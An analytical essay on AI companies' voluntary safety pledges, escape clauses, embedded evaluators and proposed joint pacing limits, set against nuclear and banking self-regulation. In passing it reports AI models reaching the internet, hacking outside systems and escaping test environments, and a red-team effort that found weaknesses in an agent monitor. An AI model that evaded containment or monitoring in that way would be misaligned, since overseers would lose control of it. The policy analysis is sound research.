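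INPO's president told the oil spill commission in 2010 that the average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. Researchers cannot say how much INPO contributed to these large improvements, because every utility belonged to it and there was no comparison group like the one in the chemical studies. Taylor and Wolak list other possible causes, including stricter federal oversight, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and payment schemes that rewarded reliability.

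### Supervisors inside banks

American regulators station teams of examiners inside the largest banks, where they can read internal records and question staff every day. Such close contact can lead to regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. An examiner may start to see problems as the bank does, or hope to work for it later.

The 2008 financial crisis exposed the weakness of this system. Taylor and Wolak point out that Citigroup built up large hidden risks in 2006 and that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not object, though it had the power to. They suspect regulatory capture, but acknowledge that the hard evidence concerns another company, the government-backed mortgage firm Fannie Mae, which found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives.

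A 2009 review for the New York Fed, led by David Beim of Columbia University, came closer to showing capture among bank examiners. Staff said supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One said they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Supervisors can also find problems and fail to act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found.

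Self-policing worked no better in banking. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme that relied on the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Evaluators who work inside an AI company would face similar pressures, especially if the company paid them or might later hire them. Rotating them regularly and having an outside organization employ them could help. But even independent evaluators would achieve little unless they reported to someone able and willing to stop the company.

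### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

INPO's members were few, shared a reputation and could see one another's conduct. They also faced real penalties and a regulator that could close their plants. AI developers meet some of these conditions better than they meet others.

**A shared reputation.** Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry. This would give developers a reason to care about each other's safety, but perhaps a weaker one than nuclear companies had. Taylor and Wolak note that countries can get electricity from other sources, so a nuclear company could lose its entire business because of a rival's accident. Banks had less to fear because the economy could not function without them. AI developers will become more like banks as more businesses depend on them.

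A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to improve their image without becoming safer. King and Lenox argue that this is a basic difference between a chemical association and a group of fishermen, who will still run out of fish if they protect only their reputation.

**Having few members** is the condition that AI developers meet most easily, since only a handful build the most advanced systems. However, INPO covered every American nuclear company, and no foreign utility could easily take their customers. An American AI association would leave out Chinese developers, which could more easily take customers from its members.

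**Visible conduct.** Nuclear plants stay in one place, use few designs and produce warning signs that can be counted, such as automatic shutdowns. Utilities could also lend each other inspectors without revealing much of commercial value. An engineer lent by one AI company to another, however, might return with the rival's best ideas, so AI developers would probably need inspectors who did not work for a competitor. The head of the US offshore drilling regulator had a similar worry about creating an oil industry version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

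**Real penalties.** Chemical companies faced little more than embarrassment, and King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how a trade association may punish its members. INPO's criticism had more effect because an insurer and a regulator acted on it. The oil spill commission warned against letting an industry's lobbyists police it. Oil executives told the commission that the safety standards of their main lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". AI developers would need an inspection body separate from the groups that lobby for them.

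When nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, they already faced a credible threat of regulation from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". President Trump's reluctance to accept new guardrails makes such a threat less credible for American AI companies. A disaster could quickly change that, as accidents did for chemicals and nuclear power, but AI safety pledges are meant in large part to prevent the first disaster.

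### When one company could win everything

A more basic difference is how much the winner stands to gain. In INPO's early years, regulators set the prices nuclear companies could charge, so a company had little to gain by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak worry that this changed as more plants began selling electricity in competitive markets. Running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour. Electricity usually sold for $50–60, but in Texas in 2011 the price reached $3,000. At $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $40,000 an hour above its running costs. At $3,000, it earns almost $3 million, so postponing a safety shutdown becomes much more tempting.

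An AI developer may have far more to gain. Suppose there are five developers, and an accident at any one of them would cost each of the five 20. A shortcut that raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point costs the developer that takes it 0.2 on average, and costs the whole group 1. If the shortcut saves only 0.1, nobody will take it. If it saves 0.5, a developer will take it unless the others impose a penalty of more than 0.3. But if the shortcut also raises the developer's chance of winning a prize worth 1,000 by one percentage point, the developer gains another 10 on average. The penalty would have to be more than 10.3, about ten times the expected damage to the entire group.

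Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. On average, they estimated a 17% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no further precautions. The study defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

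### An insurer owned by the developers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that the leading AI companies insure each other against catastrophes through a non-profit insurer they would own, modeled on the nuclear companies' insurer. Each developer would have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, because it would help pay for their accidents.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, explains why such an insurer might make developers more careful. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so one with assets of $100 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one. Ordinary insurance can make a company even less careful, because the company expects someone else to pay. But an insurer can inspect its customers, charge the riskier ones more, and refuse to cover those that ignore its advice.

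Insurers do not always do this. Trout cites cases in which they charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally one they own jointly. Trout does not expect them to create one voluntarily, so governments would have to require insurance against catastrophes and forbid a developer to meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned.

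Nuclear insurance is a limited precedent for AI. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited covers damage to its members' own plants and the income they lose while a plant is closed. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear companies must pay for harm to the public. The insurer's record therefore does not show that competing companies would cover the harm their rivals do to outsiders. AI risks are also harder to price. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear energy as the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear.

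Five developers might also be unable to pay for a very large disaster, particularly if it reduced the value of all five. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests selling some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster occurs. But investors know much less than developers about the danger, so they would struggle to price the bonds. Another suggestion is to make the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company cannot. Such a law would give each developer a financial stake in the others' safety, even if the public blamed only one of them for a disaster. It would have less effect on a developer that expected to win the whole market by taking a shortcut, and no effect where a disaster would leave nobody able to pay.

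## Pledges by single AI companies and their escape clauses

A company can make a promise about its own conduct at any time, whereas rivals must agree before they can insure or inspect one another. AI companies have made many such promises since 2018. How reliable each promise is depends on what it binds the company to do, who can check, and what the company would lose by breaking it.

### Promises from 2018 to 2024

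OpenAI made perhaps the most demanding of these pledges in its charter of April 2018, where it warned that late-stage development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

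If OpenAI kept its charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to success, the race between those two developers would end. But OpenAI decides whether a rival meets those conditions, and the charter sets no penalty for breaking the promise. In 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with a stated focus on safety, and nobody outside OpenAI can show that this breaks the promise.

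In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research into controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the research team had never received anything close to that share. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team. Although the promise named a percentage, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it, because only OpenAI knew how it divided its chips.

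The same month, seven American companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to have both employees and outsiders test new models before release and to protect model weights from theft. The commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and they included no inspector and no penalty for breaking them.

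*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to grade all 16 companies on their public disclosures about the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero, because the study measures only what outsiders could confirm.

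In May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, made further commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to say what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

Compliance with the deadline was easy to check, and some companies missed it. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready in February 2025 and published its final framework that August. That month, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google said it had honoured them, and the accusation brought it only bad publicity.

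### Promises that depend on a model's capabilities

Most company frameworks require certain safeguards if a model can do some dangerous thing. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under that policy, for example, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

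A rule that names a trigger and the action the company will take is much more precise than a promise to develop AI "responsibly". A company can adopt such a rule before the dangerous capability that would trigger it exists, when making the promise requires little sacrifice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has catalogued the elements that company policies with such rules share.

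Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows both the strength and the weakness of a single company's pledges. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to the model although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. But a company that writes its own rules can also change them just before they would apply. Shortly before the release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop certain insiders from stealing the model.

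The frameworks also leave a lot out. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Hardly any framework specified a capability level at which the company would stop development. The scores rate only what companies promised, so a company could score badly while keeping every promise it had made.

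California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in effect since 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for companies that investors value at more than $1 trillion. The law helps enforce a company's current promises, but the company can still weaken them if it publishes the revised framework and explains the change.

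### What the escape clauses allow

Several frameworks contain an escape clause that lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival acts without comparable safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 policy that in such a case "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". OpenAI wrote in the announcement of its 2025 framework that "we may adjust our requirements".

| Policy | What triggers the clause | What the company may do | Conditions |
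|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Extreme emergency only |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Hold back from adopting some of them itself | The framework presents these as recommendations to the whole industry |
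| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

Anthropic's escape clause widened considerably between 2023, when it covered a situation close to war, and 2024, when it covered an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the promise to pause unilaterally. Its rewritten policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports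 on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. A revision that spring clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit, but this offers no reassurance because every company has that freedom.

The new condition would work badly as a rule for the industry. Only one company can be in the lead, so if every developer adopted it, at most one would be bound at any time. That company's obligation would end as soon as a rival caught up, and slowing down would help the rival do so.

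### Honest conditions or empty promises

The case for escape clauses is that they make a pledge believable. Few people would expect a company to hold back for years while a careless rival took its customers, so an unconditional promise would not be credible. A conditional pledge is worth more if the company would keep it.

The assurance game supports this. Without an escape clause, restraint is the better choice in that game only if the rival is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Suppose instead that an escape clause lets the developer race if its rival does, and that the developer can detect the rival's racing at once. It then gets 1 instead of 0 when the rival races. If *p* is the chance that the rival shows restraint, restraint is now worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is still worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above zero. The clause also makes racing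 less attractive to the rival, which can no longer count on getting ahead while the developer holds back.

This argument assumes that a company can tell what its rivals are doing and judges them fairly. But each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Even honest mistakes could end conditional pledges. If each of two companies had a 10% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other had weakened its safeguards, the chance that both pledges survived a year would be only 8%.

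One careless developer could also release all the others from their pledges. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the offending rival is meant to prevent this, but it only requires OpenAI to have better safeguards than the worst company. If three companies' safeguards rated 9, 8 and 2 on some scale, the two more careful companies could both drop to just above 2 without breaking such a rule.

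Anthropic justified the clause in its 2024 policy by arguing that its own contribution to the risk would be small once a rival had acted dangerously. This argument is reasonable for misuse, because a terrorist who can get help from one company's unprotected model gains little from a second. It is much weaker when applied to developers losing control of their systems, because every badly controlled system is a separate chance of disaster. If a careless rival creates a 10% risk and a careful company adds 1%, the total is about 11%, but it rises to 19% if the careful company becomes equally careless.

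OpenAI's escape clause comes closest to an honest condition, because the company must announce that it is using the clause and share evidence that its safeguards are still stronger. Anthropic's 2026 condition is harder to defend because it depends on the company's own beliefs about its lead and the danger, which outsiders cannot observe.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Axios reported on 18 August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that rewards a model for success. On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October.

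In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described the changes it made afterwards. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

The two pauses mainly delayed OpenAI's work. They lasted about 25 days in total, and neither stopped all of it. OpenAI's business continued during the second pause. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a large set of new products on 29 September and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That delay may cost it more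 than the pauses did if investors' enthusiasm fades.

The pauses show that a company can halt its most valuable research for days without losing its place in the race. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back for the sake of others. A model that escapes its test environment endangers its own developer, so even a company that cared only about winning would have reason to stop and fix the fault. On the day of the product launch, the New York Times also reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

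### Evaluators inside Anthropic

None of these pledges gave outsiders a reliable way to check what went on inside a company. Anthropic tried to provide one in September 2026 by promising to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei proposed that the evaluators verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic made the promise alone and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

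The first evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic conceded in the announcement that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Accenture is an awkward choice for an independent check. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic pays for the evaluation and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but neither was available. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among an evaluator's requirements, including financial independence from the company it evaluates.

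That update also announced that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can remove sensitive information from what they publish. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and talking to others.

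Anthropic began to carry out its pledge within weeks, and outsiders could see that it had. Critics doubt that the arrangement can restrain the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline an audit.

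The most serious objection is about authority. A bank's supervisors have legal powers, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time and would lose only reputation. It would lose more, however, than if it had never admitted the evaluators, because the public would notice them leaving and ask why.

METR's earlier work suggests that it is willing to criticise Anthropic, its host. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of February 2026 that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise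 its report as they had discussed.

### What METR found and what it could publish

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, showed why inside access matters. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, but put the gain at less than double. The figure was important because the company's policy treats a dramatic acceleration of AI progress as a warning threshold.

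The private version was less reassuring. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The public statement was technically consistent with these figures, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

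METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, could have requested an outside review earlier, when Anthropic published its report, but had not done so.

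METR's correction came almost four months after the date the report described. If Anthropic was already improving its models at twice the old rate on that date, it had since made progress that would previously have taken more than seven months. A rival that relied on the public report would have had badly outdated information.

The same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it for eleven weeks and held some 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed perhaps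 80% of the acceleration to AI.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a removal mattered to its conclusions, but not what had been removed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check.

Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control describes the same conflict. Evidence that proved how fast Anthropic was progressing would also have shown rivals how to match its pace. Publishing a conclusion and withholding the evidence is a sensible compromise if readers trust the evaluator. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". American readers who know METR's record may accept that, but a Chinese official would have less reason to.

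Better access would not have removed all the doubt. METR worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. But much of the uncertainty came from the subject:

| METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace compared with before | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
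| Benchmark scores, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark scores, using models from all developers | 1.4 |

Suppose Anthropic had promised to improve its models no more than 1.5 times as fast as before. These figures suggest it would probably have broken the promise, but a company that disagreed could find a respectable method of measurement by which it had complied. A pledge about pace therefore needs an agreed way of measuring pace, as well as an on-site evaluator.

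The assessment did put pressure on Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, which makes the admission more credible than one in a blog post, but they could not use it to make Anthropic slow down.

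### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack other systems.
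2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The arrangement is sound on paper and extends a version of Anthropic's promise to its main American competitors. It also responds to failures that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed, in which models reached systems outside their tests. But a company could follow all four layers and still race, because they concern how carefully it works and set no limit on how fast it develops AI.

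Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president the same day praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

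Signing in public beside the president makes a breach slightly riskier, because the government is a large customer and could punish a company that embarrassed it. It is hard to predict how the government would use that power, since the president also wants the companies to press ahead. Nuclear utilities heeded their inspectors because an insurer and a regulator acted on what the inspectors found. Under the accord, reports of a problem go no further than the company's own directors.

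*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the science of testing AI models and about the independence of outside evaluators. Without common standards, one company could give its auditor the kind of access METR had, another could offer only a short tour, and both could say they had kept the accord.

The White House and some of the leading companies have released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards a self-regulation standard but finds that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. According to the accord, laws may eventually make its four layers compulsory. Until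 they do, a signatory could dismiss its auditor without being fined, though it would face awkward questions.

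## What a joint limit among AI companies would need

AI companies' safety promises have mostly been parallel pledges, in which each company decides for itself how far to hold back. Under a joint limit, each would hold back on condition that the others did too. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead, but Anthropic would keep the whole lead if every developer delayed by six weeks.

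A joint limit is harder to set up than a pledge. The companies must measure the same thing in the same way, or each will claim to be within the limit. They also need a judge they all trust, because each will stop holding back if it thinks another has cheated. And since they are competitors, the law must allow them to make such an agreement.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that developers should start designing the tools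 before the government got involved.

In September, Amodei called on companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The second essay, published on 30 November, proposed legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
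2. The government or licensed testers would examine models, and could block internal training as well as release.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as they already do at Anthropic.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until safety and security had improved to match.

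The waiting period and the capability thresholds would be joint limits imposed by law. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise.

OpenAI made its own proposal in two stages. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities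 improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

OpenAI complains that careful companies may fall behind. It says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it had no shared standard for judging whether a rival would have paused too. But its proposal does not name a first threshold, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty. Pachocki gave no starting date either (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). So far, OpenAI has only offered to negotiate a commitment.

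Stanciuc also recalls that Altman and Pachocki had both said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. The two positions are compatible if each company maintains some minimum level of safety whatever its rivals do, and the joint limit covers the further precautions that no company could take alone.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

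log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Perplexity is *e* raised to this power. Lower figures mean better predictions. Here are two imaginary models predicting the same four tokens:

| | Probabilities given to the actual tokens | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1.04 | 2.83 |
| Model B | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.69 | 2 |

Model B's perplexity of 2 means that its predictions are as good, on average, as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

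OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on some of its own computer code. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest model. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict, and that other training methods mainly put it to use. If so, a fall in perplexity could be an early sign of new capabilities, before anyone had thought of a test for them. Perplexity works equally well as a measure whether people or AI systems did the research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds that the measure has remained useful while many benchmarks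 have become obsolete.

The companies would have to choose a threshold quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. At the old rate, OpenAI would have needed about four and a half years to reach a threshold set 0.1 below its latest model's log-perplexity. At the new rate it would need less than eight months, so its models could pass the threshold during a year of negotiations. The acceleration may be smaller than it appears, since OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of code.

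Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing one company's models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its perplexity look lower. Model B gave its four tokens a combined probability of 1/16. If another company's model gave the same text the same probability but split it into eight tokens, its log-perplexity would be 0.35, half of Model B's, although both models had predicted the text equally well. Measuring per character instead of per token would solve this problem.

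The companies would also need a common test. OpenAI's own code would be a poor choice, because its models may have learned from similar code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could put together a shared set of test data fairly easily.

### What perplexity misses

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan also saw three drawbacks in a limit based on perplexity.

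First, perplexity leaves out what models learn later through reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower perplexity than o3, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

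OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the companies had set a limit just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023, OpenAI could have made most of its progress over those years without crossing it.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily manipulate the measure. A company near the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 0.8, its log-perplexity is 0.22. The company could raise that to 0.69 by making the model less confident, so that it gives the correct token a probability of only 0.5, and the model would still rank the same token first. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows more generally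 that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity, because perplexity also depends on the models' confidence.

An auditor could spot and reverse a change this simple. Larsen and colleagues worry about subtler tricks, and about honest changes in training methods that make the figures hard to interpret. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give models some extra training to bring out any ability a company has hidden.

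The third objection is more serious, because it implies that a perplexity limit could make AI more dangerous. Companies that could not improve their pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks for this training, and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning alone might be able to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome a perplexity limit as a first standard that companies could extend. That is reasonable if companies extend it quickly, but a year or two with only a perplexity limit might mainly change how they race.

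Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than they seem to in this exchange. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and listed advances outside pretraining as one of the proposal's problems. Kaplan would also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Limits on compute and on AI-driven research

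Companies could limit compute instead, which is easier to check but constrains AI progress less as algorithms improve. One METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers a limit based on perplexity because more efficient use of compute seems to account for much of the recent acceleration.

Amodei's waiting period targets AI systems that help build their successors. If a company finishes a new model every 90 days and uses each one to develop the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to at most 104 days, and a 90-day wait to at most 180. If AI shortened the cycle to 14 days, a 14-day wait would double it. A fixed wait therefore slows a company more the faster its research is moving.

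This limit would also be simpler to check than a limit on the pace of research, which METR found hard to measure at Anthropic. An evaluator would mainly need records of which model did which work. But there would still be disputes about what the limit covers. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, and staff can use those models for safety and security research from the first day. A company could describe work on capabilities as safety research, and some experiments serve both purposes.

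Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. These figures would help an evaluator notice when a company followed the letter of a waiting period but not its purpose.

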